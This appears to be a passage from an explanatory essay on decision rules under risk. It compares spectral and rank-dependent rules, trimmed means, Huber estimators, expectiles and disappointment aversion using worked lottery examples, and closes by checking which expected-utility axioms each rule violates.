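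One criterion statisticians use to choose between such summaries is efficiency, which measures how little an estimate varies from sample to sample, compared with the best possible. gjm pointed out that for large samples from a normal distribution, the mean has an efficiency of 1 and the median about 0.64. But gjm conceded that it's doubtful whether this criterion is relevant to Armstrong's question, because someone choosing between lotteries already has the distributions and doesn't need to estimate anything from a sample.

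### Spectral rules

The cut points needn't have equal weights. The statistician John Tukey's trimean counts the median twice, and gjm thought it was probably better than the mean of the quartiles for most purposes. If the quartiles are 0, 10 and 50, their plain average is 20 and the trimean is (0 + 2 × 10 + 50) / 4 = 17.5.

The weights needn't be at evenly spaced points either. A spectral rule values a lottery by a weighted average of its quantiles, with any fixed non-negative weights that sum to one. Nguyen (2026), in *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences*, writes the value of a lottery X as

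W(X) = ∫₀¹ Q_τ(X) dμ(τ),

where μ, the spectrum, specifies how much weight each level τ gets. Many familiar rules are special cases:

| Rule | Weights | Safe | Usual | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Even over all levels | 10 | −8 | 20 |
| Median | All at 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Mean of quantiles, n = 10 | 1/9 at each of 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 | 10 | −10.6 | 0 |
| Trimean | 1/4 at 0.25, 1/2 at 0.5, 1/4 at 0.75 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
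| Average of the worst quarter | Even from 0 to 0.25 | 10 | −77 | 0 |

A trimmed mean is also a spectral rule, with even weights over the middle of the range and none at the ends.

The last row of the table is the idea behind expected shortfall, which people in finance use to measure risk. *Expected Shortfall* describes it as the average of a given percentage of the worst losses. For a level α, the formula is

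ES_α(X) = −(1/α) ∫₀^α Q_τ(X) dτ.

The minus sign turns losses into positive numbers, so a cautious investor prefers a low expected shortfall. At α = 0.25, Usual has an expected shortfall of 77.

In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (2001), Acerbi asked which other weights would give an acceptable measure of risk, and required the measure to be coherent, meaning that it meets four conditions. A position that never pays less than another must not count as riskier. Doubling a position must double its risk, and adding a sure amount of cash must reduce the risk by that amount. The risk of two positions held together must be no greater than the sum of their separate risks (subadditivity). Acerbi proved that a measure that weights the levels τ by a function φ(τ) is coherent if and only if φ is non-negative, integrates to one and never increases as τ rises, so that worse cases get at least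 as much weight as better ones.

A single quantile doesn't satisfy this, because it puts all the weight on one level and none on the levels below. This is why the investor from the previous section, who went by the 0.05-quantile, lent all of her 100 to one of two firms that each had an independent 4% chance of paying nothing back. Suppose she goes by the average of the worst 5% of cases instead. If she lends to one firm, these cases consist of a 4% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of 100, which average 20. If she splits the money, they consist of a 0.16% chance of nothing and a 4.84% chance of 50, which average 48.4, so she splits it.

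The mean of quantiles has the same defect as a single quantile, because it gives no weight to the levels between its cut points. Suppose each firm has a 20% chance of failing and the investor averages the quartiles. If she lends to one firm, all three quartiles are 100. If she splits the money, there is a 36% chance that at least one firm fails, so the lower quartile drops to 50 and the average to about 83. She therefore lends everything to one firm, even though the mean is 80 either way and splitting would cut her chance of losing everything from 20% to 4%.

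Acerbi didn't think theory could narrow the choice to one set of weights. Any φ that meets the conditions is a legitimate attitude to risk, and no purely financial argument favours one over another. This gives Houshalter a better reply to Lumifer, since the weights can express how much a person cares about bad cases compared with good ones. But it doesn't help Armstrong's version much. Someone who uses n = 10 cares equally about the levels 0.1 and 0.2 and not at all about the levels in between, and it is hard to think of a reason for that attitude.

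### Comonotonic additivity

Nguyen gives five general conditions that together make a rule spectral. The value of a lottery must depend only on its distribution. A lottery that pays at least as much in every state must have at least as high a value. Adding a sure amount to every outcome must add the same amount to the value. The fourth is a technical continuity condition. The fifth, comonotonic additivity, is the most important for the result.

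Two risky assets are comonotonic if they never move in opposite directions. An ice-cream stall and a lemonade stall might both earn more the sunnier it gets, while an umbrella shop earns more in the rain. Someone who owns the ice-cream stall and the umbrella shop has some protection against bad weather, so the two together may be worth more to her than the sum of their separate values. Owning both stalls gives her no such protection. Comonotonic additivity requires the value of a comonotonic pair to equal the sum of the separate values. The mean is additive for every pair of assets.

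Breaking a lottery into simpler pieces shows why this leads to a weighted average of quantiles. Usual is the same as losing 100 for sure and holding a ticket that pays 115 with probability 0.8. These two pieces are comonotonic because the sure loss is constant. If w(p) is the value of a ticket that pays 1 with probability p, the value of Usual is therefore −100 + 115 × w(0.8).

- For the mean, w(0.8) is 0.8, which gives −8.
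- For the median, w(0.8) is 1, which gives 15.
- For the mean of quantiles with n = 10, seven of the nine cut points are above 0.2, so w(0.8) is 7/9, which gives −10.6.

We can break up any lottery with finitely many outcomes in the same way. Each further ticket pays only when the one before it also pays, so the pieces are comonotonic and we can add their values. The function w therefore determines the whole rule, and w(p) is the total weight that the rule gives to quantile levels above 1 − p. Nguyen proves more generally that, for all lotteries with bounded outcomes, a rule satisfying the five conditions is a spectral rule with exactly one spectrum.

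### Choosing weights for a group

Nguyen's main result concerns a group whose members are quantile maximisers with different values of τ. On a pension board, for example, one member might look at the 0.05-quantile of each portfolio, another at the median and a third at the 0.9-quantile. The weak Pareto principle requires the group to find X at least as good as Y whenever every member does. Nguyen proves that a spectral rule for the group satisfies this principle if and only if it puts all its weight on levels that members use. The strong version also requires the group to strictly prefer X if, in addition, at least one member does. A spectral rule satisfies the strong version if and only if it puts all its weight on members' levels and gives each of those levels some weight.

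For example, suppose one member uses 0.25, another uses 0.75, and they agree to compromise on the median. They have to choose between these two lotteries:

| Lottery | Pay-offs | 0.25-quantile | Median | 0.75-quantile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 with probability 0.6, 11 otherwise | 1 | 1 | 11 | 5 |
| Y | 0 with probability 0.4, 10 otherwise | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Both members prefer X, but ranking by the median puts Y first. Nguyen gives the name "phantom level" to a quantile level that no member uses. A group that ranks lotteries by a single quantile can satisfy the weak Pareto principle only if one of its members uses that quantile. That member is then a dictator, meaning that the group always ranks lotteries as she does. If the group instead uses the average of the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles, X is worth 6 and Y is worth 5, so the group prefers X, as its members do.

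The mean also favours Y. It gives weight to every level, so it can go against the unanimous choice of any finite group of quantile maximisers. The plain average of the quartiles favours Y too, by 6.7 to 4.3, because the median is one of the quartiles. This result doesn't show anything wrong with the mean as a rule for one person. It gives a group of quantile maximisers a way to choose its cut points, which Armstrong's proposal doesn't give an individual, but the group still has to decide how much weight each member's level gets.

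Under a weaker principle, the group has to follow its members only when they all agree on how a lottery compares with a sure amount. Nguyen shows that the weight can then go anywhere between the lowest and highest levels that members use, so the median is acceptable in the example.

A committee can also compromise on a single level when all the options have distributions of the same shape. Suppose its three members use levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 to choose among portfolios with normally distributed returns. Averaging their three quantiles gives the same ranking as using the single level 0.165. This is lower than the average of the three levels, 0.217, because the committee averages quantiles of the normal distribution rather than the levels themselves.

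### Weighting ranks and keeping utilities

Spectral rules average the outcomes themselves, so each extra unit counts the same whether a person already has a lot or a little. That is implausible if the outcomes are sums of money, but we can replace each outcome with its utility and then weight by rank as before. The economist John Quiggin proposed such a theory, now called rank-dependent utility, in 1982. Menahem Yaari's dual theory of 1987 leaves amounts of money unchanged and represents a person's attitude to risk entirely through the weights, so it is a spectral rule for money.

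The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of this approach as an account of rational choice, which she calls risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose a lottery has outcomes x₁ to xₙ, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Its value is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

This formula starts with the utility the person is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. The risk function r, which is the same as w in the ticket calculation, never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

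*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) gives the example of someone choosing between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 0.2 chance of failing (utility 1), a 0.5 chance of doing moderately well (utility 4), a 0.29 chance of doing very well (utility 6) and a 0.01 chance of doing amazingly well (utility 7). It therefore gives a utility of at least 1, with a 0.8 chance of at least 3 more, a 0.3 chance of at least another 2, and a 0.01 chance of another 1.

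- With r(p) = p, the start-up is worth 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, so he just prefers it to the job.
- With r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, so he takes the job.
- With r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88, so he clearly prefers the start-up.

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) sets out the same theory as a weighted average of utilities. The weight of each outcome is r applied to the probability of doing at least that well, minus r applied to the probability of doing better. With r(p) = p², the weight of failure in the start-up example is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, although its probability is only 0.2. The weight of doing very well falls from 0.29 to about 0.09.

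The mean of quantiles also fits this formula, with a risk function shaped like a staircase. For the same utilities, the start-up scores 4.67 on the average of the quartiles and 3.78 on the mean of quantiles with n = 10, so the choice between the start-up and the job again depends on n.

A curved utility function doesn't distinguish between different reasons for avoiding risk. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* compares two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin toss between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much pleasure from the second $50 as from the first, but would rather have the guarantee than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to give both a utility function that flattens out as the amount of money grows. In Buchak's theory, Alice's preference comes from her utilities and Bob's from his risk function.

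The distinction also affects what they choose when more money is at stake. Buchak draws on a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110 however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility and her utility function never curves upwards, she must also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Rank weights don't have this consequence. Suppose Bob values every dollar equally and r(0.5) is 0.47. The small bet is worth −100 + 0.47 × 210 = −1.3 to him, so he declines it. But he accepts a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining $1,200, which is worth −1,000 + 0.47 × 2,200 = 34.

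Buchak's theory also helps answer the complaint that "utility" just means the thing whose mean a person maximises. She proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than those of expected utility theory, then those preferences determine the person's probabilities, risk function and utilities (up to the choice of zero and unit). We can therefore infer people's utilities from their choices without assuming that they maximise mean utility.

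### Rules with infinite weights

In the usual statement of Buchak's theory, r must be continuous and strictly increasing. If r were flat anywhere, some improvements to a lottery would add nothing to its value, and Buchak holds that every possible improvement should add something. This requirement excludes single quantiles and the mean of quantiles. Under the mean of quantiles with n = 10, raising the prize in Long shot from 2,000 to 3,000 leaves its value at zero.

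Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, showed how to give one part of the distribution priority while still letting every improvement count. By convention, r ranges from 0 to 1, but a range from 0 to 5 would just multiply every value by five and leave the ranking of lotteries the same. If r grows without limit, however, we get new rules. For example, r(p) = tan(πp/2) goes to infinity as p approaches 1, which gives infinite weight to the worst outcome. Someone who uses this function first compares the worst outcomes of two lotteries. If these are equal, she ignores them and compares the rest using their finite weights.

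This differs from ordinary maximin, which treats two lotteries as equally good whenever their worst outcomes are the same. Easwaran compares a lottery that is equally likely to pay 2 or 0 with one that is equally likely to pay 2, x or 0. The worst outcome is 0 in both. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them when x is 1. The two are equally good when x is about 0.73 if r(p) = tan(πp/2), and when x is about 0.83 if r(p) = −log(1 − p). So people who agree on giving priority to the worst outcome can still differ in how cautious they are about the other outcomes.

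The infinite weight can also go on the median, as it does with r(p) = tan(πp), and Easwaran calls the result something like a "maximedian" rule. Suppose one lottery pays 2 with probability 0.1, another pays 14 with probability 0.1, and both pay 16 otherwise. Someone who looks only at the median is indifferent, but someone who follows Easwaran's rule prefers the second, because the worst tenth of the distribution still has positive weight. Manski broke such ties with further quantiles, whereas Easwaran's rule uses a weighted average that takes account of how large the differences are.

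We can also give infinite weight to several levels at once, such as 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. Unlike in a mean of quantiles, a gain at one of these levels can't make up for a loss at another, so the rule gives no ranking if one lottery is better at 1/6 and another is better at 5/6. Easwaran says it isn't obvious what anyone would use such a rule for.

Giving infinite weight to the median alone avoids this problem. But when two lotteries have different medians, a person who does this is no more careful about rare disasters than an ordinary median maximiser.

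## What do trimmed means and other robust statistics do with extreme outcomes?

Statisticians were limiting the effect of extreme values long before anyone suggested doing so to choose between lotteries. A commenter on Armstrong's post about the mean of quantiles asked why he was reinventing the wheel, and another, twanvl, pointed to the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean is the ordinary mean when nothing is cut from the ends of the distribution, and it approaches the median as the share cut from each end approaches 50%. It is therefore the kind of compromise that Armstrong was looking for. It has a large literature, but most of it is about estimation, and some of its arguments don't apply to choosing between lotteries.

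### Estimating the mean or replacing it

Suppose a person wants to maximise expected utility but doesn't know the probabilities and has only a list of past results, a few of which may be wrong. One mistyped figure can badly distort an average, so a robust statistic may give her a better estimate of the true mean, which is still what she wants to know. Someone else may know every probability exactly and still prefer to rank lotteries by their trimmed means.

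Median-of-means estimates the mean by splitting the results into groups of equal size, averaging each group and taking the median of those averages. With 900 results in nine groups of 100, one extreme result distorts only one average, and at least five averages would have to be distorted to move the median far.

The method works because the average of a large group is usually close to the true mean. If single results have a standard deviation of σ, the average of m independent results has a standard deviation of σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group's average has at least a 75% chance of lying within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median of nine averages can fall outside that range only if at least five of them do, and the chance of that is below 5%. With groups of 100, the range is within 0.2σ of the true mean. The range shrinks as the groups grow, so median-of-means approaches the true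 mean.

Houshalter also suggested a version of this as a decision rule. We imagine drawing m outcomes from a lottery and averaging them, and we value the lottery at the median of that average. If m stays fixed, this is a new aim, not an estimate of the old one. The three lotteries from the first section were these: Safe pays 10 for sure, Usual pays 15 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 otherwise, and Long shot pays 2,000 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. Usual comes first when m is 3 or less, Safe when m is between 4 and 68, and Long shot from 69 onward, because 69 draws are more likely than not to include the prize. As with n in the mean of quantiles, someone has to choose m, and the ranking depends on that choice.

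Robust statistics can also give inaccurate estimates. Fifty draws from Long shot have a 61% chance of including no prize, in which case every method estimates its value as zero. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) describes this problem for the entropic risk measure, which gives exponentially more weight to larger losses. The rarest losses affect that measure most but often don't appear in a finite sample, so the estimated risk is too low. Trimming makes this worse by discarding some of the rare results that do appear.

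If the distribution is lopsided, more data won't make the trimmed mean approach the true mean. With 10% cut from each end, the trimmed mean of a sample from Long shot approaches 0 as the sample grows, while the true mean is 20.

None of this is a failure for someone whose aim isn't the mean. *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* points out that although people who maximise the median get less utility on average, people who maximise the average do badly when judged by the median. To assess a robust statistic as an aim, we need to look at how it ranks lotteries with known probabilities.

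### Cutting, replacing and capping

Trimming 10% from each end of Usual removes 0.1 from the probability of −100 and 0.1 from the probability of 15. That leaves 0.1 at −100 and 0.7 at 15, so the trimmed mean is (−10 + 10.5) / 0.8, or about 0.6. In Long shot, the prize falls entirely within the top 10%, so trimming leaves only zeros.

The winsorised mean replaces extreme outcomes instead of removing them. It raises every outcome below the 0.1-quantile to that quantile, lowers every outcome above the 0.9-quantile to that quantile, and then takes the ordinary mean. The 0.1-quantile of Usual is already −100, so winsorising changes nothing and the value of Usual stays at −8.

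| Rule | Safe | Usual | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | −8 | 20 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Winsorised mean, 10% at each end | 10 | −8 | 0 |
| Huber's estimator, cap of 50 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Expectile, β = 1 | 10 | −23.3 | 10.05 |
| Median | 10 | 15 | 0 |

Safe wins under both trimming and winsorising, but the result depends on the share trimmed. Long shot comes first when less than about 0.5% is trimmed from each end, and Usual comes first when more than about 17% is. The trimmed mean changes continuously as the share or the probabilities change, whereas the mean of quantiles jumps. Both the trimmed mean and the winsorised mean are spectral rules.

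Peter Huber took a different approach in 1964. The mean is the point at which the pull of the outcomes above it balances the pull of those below, if each outcome pulls in proportion to its distance and its probability. Huber capped the distance. His estimate is the value v that solves

E[ψ(X − v)] = 0,

where ψ(d) equals d for distances up to a, and stays at a or −a beyond that. Statisticians call anything defined by an equation of this kind an M-estimator. For Usual with a cap of 50, the 15 pulls upward with a force of 0.8 × (15 − v) and the −100 pulls downward with a force of 0.2 × 50 = 10. These balance at v = 2.5.

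A very small cap gives the median and a very large one gives the mean. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, shows that *v* depends only on the part of the distribution within a distance *a* of *v*. Moving outcomes around beyond that range doesn't change *v*, as long as they stay on the same side of *v*.

Taggart works at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which uses the associated Huber loss to score temperature forecasts. The loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. The bureau wanted the score to be better for five errors of 1°C than for four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, and better for a perfect forecast and one error of 9°C than for errors of 8°C and 4°C. Average absolute error gets the first comparison wrong and average squared error gets the second wrong, but Huber loss with a cap of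 3 gets both right.

Huber's estimator can also guide someone who maximises expected money when gains and losses are capped. *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* (2023) adapts an example of Taggart's in which an investor can buy a house at a fixed price and sell it later at an uncertain one. Suppose a contract caps both her profit and her loss at 50, and the tax system treats gains and losses alike. To maximise expected money, she should buy exactly when Huber's estimator of the sale price, with a cap of 50, is above the purchase price. Where a contract or a limited budget sets such a cap, the choice of a is not arbitrary. Without one, anyone who uses the rule needs another reason to treat a loss of 5,000 like a loss of 50.

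If nothing caps her profits or losses but taxes fall on them unequally, the right threshold is an expectile. This is the value v that solves

E[(X − v)⁺] = (1 + β) × E[(v − X)⁺],

where the superscript means that we count only positive differences. The left side is the average amount by which outcomes exceed v, and the expectation on the right is the average shortfall. With β = 0 this gives the mean. An investor who keeps half of any profit and bears losses in full should use β = 1.

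Expectiles put extra weight on shortfalls, but they are not robust statistics, because a single extreme outcome can change them by any amount. Raising the prize in Long shot to 2 million increases its expectile from about 10 to about 10,050.

### How much probability a disaster needs

The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of probability that can move it as far as we like by being placed on extreme enough values. It is zero for the mean and expectiles, 10% for a mean with 10% trimmed or winsorised at each end, 1/n for the mean of n−1 quantiles, and one half for the median and Huber's estimator.

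The next table shows a version of Usual in which the loss is a million and its probability varies. The lottery still pays 15 otherwise.

| Probability of the loss | Mean | Trimmed mean, 10% | Huber's estimator, cap of 50 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −49,986 | 15 | 12.4 | 15 |
| 0.11 | −109,987 | −12,485 | 8.8 | 15 |
| 0.20 | −199,988 | −124,987 | 2.5 | 15 |

Someone who chooses by the trimmed mean ignores the loss until its probability reaches 10%. Above that, the loss soon outweighs all the other outcomes. The loss affects Huber's estimator at every probability, but only mildly.

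A high breakdown point is valuable in estimation because nearly half the data could be wrong, but it is alarming in choice. When the probability of losing a million is 0.49, the lottery's value under Huber's estimator is about −33, so a person who followed it would rather take that risk than pay 34 to avoid it.

### The influence function is a utility function

The breakdown point is about large shares of probability. For very small ones, statisticians use the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced. Let T be a statistic and F a lottery. We mix F with a tiny probability ε of getting x, and calculate how fast T changes:

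IF(x) = lim [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε, as ε goes to zero.

Here δₓ is the lottery that gives x for sure. Suppose F is equally likely to pay anything between 0 and 100. Four possible additions then have the following influence.

| Statistic | x = 55 | x = 70 | x = 95 | x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 20 | 45 | 999,950 |
| Expectile, β = 1 | 9.6 | 20.2 | 37.9 | 707,077 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 6.25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
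| Huber's estimator, cap of 25 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An influence of 50 means that a one-in-a-thousand chance of x raises the value of the lottery by about 0.05. The trimmed mean, Huber's estimator and the median all have an upper limit of 50 here, but they reach it at different values of x. Under the median, all outcomes above 50 count equally, while under the trimmed mean, improvements count up to 90.

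Adding a small chance of a million raises a trimmed mean, even though trimming removes the million itself. The added probability sits at the top, so trimming then cuts less of the original lottery's top tenth, and the average of what remains goes up.

Economists arrived at the same function from another direction. Experiments had shown that people systematically violate the independence axiom, and Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, asked how much of the standard analysis could do without it. Suppose a person values lotteries by a function V that changes smoothly with the probabilities. For any lottery G close to F,

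V(G) − V(F) ≈ ∫ U(x; F) dG(x) − ∫ U(x; F) dF(x).

The right side is a difference in expected utility, so she ranks small changes to F as an expected utility maximiser would, using a utility function U(x; F) that depends on F. Machina called U(x; F) the local utility function.

Let G be F mixed with a probability ε of x. The right side then becomes ε times the difference between U(x; F) and its average under F, and dividing by ε gives the influence function. U(x; F) and the influence function therefore differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect choices, as Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2024) set out in *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus*.

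The robust rules are therefore closer to orthodox theory than they first appear. Someone who follows a rule with bounded influence treats small changes in probability as an expected utility maximiser with bounded utility would. For the lottery in the table, the local utility of someone who uses the 10% trimmed mean rises in a straight line from 10 to 90 and is flat on either side.

The resemblance holds only for small changes. *Local utility functions* (Bardsley 1993) gives a formula for the local utilities of several common rules and notes that they don't stay the same under large changes in risk. In the example with the loss of a million, raising the probability of the loss has no effect on the trimmed mean until it passes 10%. The lower cut point then moves from 15 to −1,000,000, and the local utility function no longer flattens out before it reaches the loss. Raising the probability from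 10% to 11% lowers the trimmed mean from 15 to −12,485. An expected utility maximiser whose utility has fixed bounds never faces such a sudden drop.

Local utilities also reveal attitudes to risk. Machina showed that a person with smooth preferences dislikes every mean-preserving spread exactly when all her local utility functions are concave, meaning that they never bend upwards. The trimmed mean's local utility bends upwards at the lower cut point, where it goes from flat to rising, so someone who uses it welcomes some extra risk among the bad outcomes. For example, if we split the 0.2 chance of −100 in Usual into a 0.1 chance of −200 and a 0.1 chance of 0, the mean stays at −8. But the trimmed mean rises from 0.6 to 13.1, because the cut now removes the entire loss, and the new lottery beats Safe. This is a strange result for the many people who are interested in robust rules because they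 are cautious about extremes.

The median fits Machina's theory less well because its influence function jumps. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a related example, the probability that a result is no higher than a fixed level. Its influence function jumps at that level, so it has no continuous local utility. For a lottery like Usual, a tiny change in the probabilities doesn't move the median, so every small addition is equally good.

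### Ranks and distances

How much an outcome matters under a trimmed mean depends on its rank, as it does under the other rules that statisticians call L-estimators. For these rules, the slope of the local utility function at an outcome x depends on F(x), the probability of doing no better than x. Under Huber's estimator, the slope depends instead on how far x is from v, the value of the lottery.

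This matters when the stakes change. If every outcome in the three lotteries were a hundredth as large, the trimmed means would shrink by the same factor and Safe would still rank first. But a cap of 50 would have no effect, because no outcome would be more than 20 from the value of its lottery. Huber's estimator would then equal the mean, and Long shot would rank first. A person who follows it therefore goes by expected value when stakes are small and becomes less sensitive to extremes as the stakes grow. That seems more sensible than discarding the same tenth of the distribution whether the losses in it are trivial or ruinous.

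Statisticians have had reasons to favour ranks. In *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location*, Bickel and Lehmann (1975) compared three classes of statistics, including both of these, without assuming symmetric distributions. They found that only trimmed means and certain other weighted averages of quantiles were both robust and guaranteed to be highly efficient relative to the mean, whatever the distribution. But efficiency matters only when you have to work from a sample, as gjm conceded to Armstrong.

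### When an improvement lowers the value

Huber's ψ never decreases, so improving an outcome either increases its upward pull or leaves it unchanged, and the balance point v never falls. Redescending M-estimators, including a well-known one designed by John Tukey, lack this property. Their ψ rises at first and then returns to zero, so values far from the centre have no pull.

A crude version shows how improving a prize can lower a lottery's value. Let the value v be the probability-weighted mean of the outcomes within 20 of v, ignoring the rest. (If several values of v qualify, we take the one with the smallest average squared distance from all the outcomes, counting every distance above 20 as 20.) Consider a lottery that pays 25 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise. Both outcomes count, so v is 13.75. If the 25 is raised to 100, it is too far away to count, and v drops to 10. A person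 who followed this rule would choose the original lottery over a sure 12, but the sure 12 over the improved lottery. Tukey's smoother function, with the same cut-off, gives about 11.3 before the improvement and 10 after it.

This rules out redescending estimators for choosing between lotteries, since they can rank a lottery below one that it dominates. Yet the same feature makes them good at estimation. Klooster and Nielsen (2025) showed that when the bad data lie mostly on one side, the median and Huber's estimator don't converge on the right answer as the sample grows, but Tukey's does. It makes sense to ignore a measurement of 100 among many near 10, because it is probably a mistake, but a 25% chance of winning 100 is a real part of a lottery.

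### Disappointment aversion

Expectiles have a long history in decision theory under another name. In 1991 the economist Faruk Gul proposed a theory of disappointment aversion, in which a person compares each outcome with the value of the lottery she chose. Outcomes below that value disappoint her, and outcomes above it elate her. The theory uses a utility function u and a number β that measures how much more disappointment counts than elation.

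Gul defined the value of a lottery by an equation in which that value appears on both sides. In *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026) prove that the equation's solution is always an expectile of utility, a connection they describe as unexpected. Expected elation must be 1 + β times expected disappointment, which is the investor's condition from above with utilities in place of prices. Whitney Newey and James Powell introduced expectiles into econometrics in 1987 as a form of least squares that penalises errors in one direction more heavily.

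They also give a set of axioms for the theory. A person's preferences over acts, in Savage's sense, must meet three conditions:

- Probabilistic sophistication: she prefers acts that make better outcomes more likely, so she respects stochastic dominance.
- Invariant biseparability: we can separate her utilities from her attitude to uncertainty. Adding a constant to the utility of every outcome, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, does the same to the value of the act.
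- Disappointment hedging: suppose two acts are equally good, and a third act disappoints her in the same states as the first. Then combining the third act with the second, half and half in terms of utility, is at least as good as combining it with the first.

Suppose an ice-cream stall and an umbrella shop are equally good to her, and a lemonade stall disappoints on the same rainy days as the ice-cream stall. Disappointment hedging requires her to find lemonade and umbrellas at least as good as lemonade and ice cream. Her preferences meet all three conditions if and only if she maximises an expectile of utility with β of zero or more. Her choices determine β uniquely, and her utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

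Bellini and colleagues also derive this rule by assuming a cautious person who values an act by its lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. If she also respects dominance and satisfies betweenness, which means that a mixture of two equally good acts is as good as either, she must be maximising an expectile.

We can measure β with four questions. Suppose someone whose utility is proportional to money values a coin toss between 0 and 90 at 30, a toss between 30 and 90 at 50, and a toss between 0 and 30 at 10. In this theory, the first answer always lies halfway in utility between the other two, as 30 does here between 10 and 50. We then ask what probability q of getting 50, with 10 otherwise, would be as good to her as a sure 30. The formula is β = (2q − 1) / (1 − q), so an answer of 2/3 gives β = 1. Someone who maximises expected utility would answer 1/2, which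 gives β = 0.

The caution in this theory provides a different kind of robustness from trimming. Bellini and colleagues prove that, for β of zero or more, the expectile equals the lowest expected utility an opponent could produce by multiplying the odds of any one event by 1 + β. In Usual, the odds of the loss are 1 to 4. With β = 1, the opponent doubles them to 2 to 4, which makes the probability of the loss 1/3 and the value −23.3. Rare disasters therefore count for more, which protects a person who has underestimated the chance of a bad outcome. Trimming instead makes rare extremes count for less, to avoid giving them too much weight.

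Expectiles can also arise from learning. Suppose an animal or a program estimates the reward from an action and, after each try, adjusts the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the reward minus the estimate. If it adjusts equally in both directions, and the fractions shrink at a suitable rate, the estimate converges to the mean. Bellini and colleagues prove that if the learner weights negative errors by 1 + β, the estimate converges to the expectile. They connect this with evidence that dopamine neurons signal prediction errors and that good and bad surprises can affect learning unequally. A program that reacts twice as strongly to bad surprises would learn to value Usual at −23.3 instead of −8, even if its designers only meant it to estimate the mean.

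## Which axioms of expected utility does each rule break?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that anyone whose choices don't maximise the mean of some utility function must violate completeness, transitivity, continuity or independence. The table shows which of these each rule violates. It also covers betweenness, an axiom weaker than independence, which requires that a person never rank a mixture of two lotteries above both or below both. Finally, it covers weak respect for stochastic dominance, which requires never preferring a lottery to one that dominates it, and strict respect, which requires always preferring the lottery that dominates.

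| Rule | Complete | Transitive | Continuity | Independence | Betweenness | Weak dominance | Strict dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mean of quartiles | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Expectile, β = 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rank-dependent utility, r(p) = p² | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
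| Expected utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The entries assume that each lottery has finitely many outcomes and that utility always rises as outcomes improve. Every rule in the table satisfies the axioms in the first two columns because it gives each lottery a number, and numbers can always be ranked. Weak dominance holds because raising some of a lottery's quantiles never lowers the number any rule gives it. The rules differ in the other four columns.

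### Continuity

Suppose someone prefers 10 to 5 and 5 to 0. Continuity requires that some mixture of 10 and 0 be as good to her as a sure 5. If she ranks lotteries by their medians, no such mixture exists, because a lottery that pays 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a median of 0 when p is at most 0.5 and 10 when p is higher.

The mean of quartiles has the same problem, since it can only value these mixtures at 0, 3⅓, 6⅔ or 10. The trimmed mean rises steadily from 0 to 10 as p goes from 0.1 to 0.9, and equals 5 at p = 0.5.

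Some people have good reasons to reject continuity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the axiom fails if any outcome is infinitely good or bad. Someone who thinks that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for a penny also rejects it. But believing that no amount of money can outweigh some outcomes doesn't justify the median maximiser's preferences. She violates continuity with three modest amounts of money, and she is indifferent between a 51% chance of 10 and a 99% chance of 10.

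### Independence and betweenness

A median maximiser prefers a 60% chance of 10 to a sure 5, because the medians are 10 and 5. Now suppose she has only a 60% chance of getting the option she picks, and otherwise gets 0. The first option becomes a 36% chance of 10, with a median of 0, and the second becomes a 60% chance of 5, with a median of 5. She now prefers the second, which violates independence because we mixed both options with the same outcome in the same proportion.

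She still satisfies betweenness, as does anyone who maximises a fixed quantile. Suppose the τ-quantiles of two lotteries are a and b, with a ≤ b.

- At any level below a, both distribution functions are below τ, so the mixture's is too. Its quantile is therefore at least a.
- At b, both distribution functions are at least τ, so the mixture's is too. Its quantile is therefore at most b.

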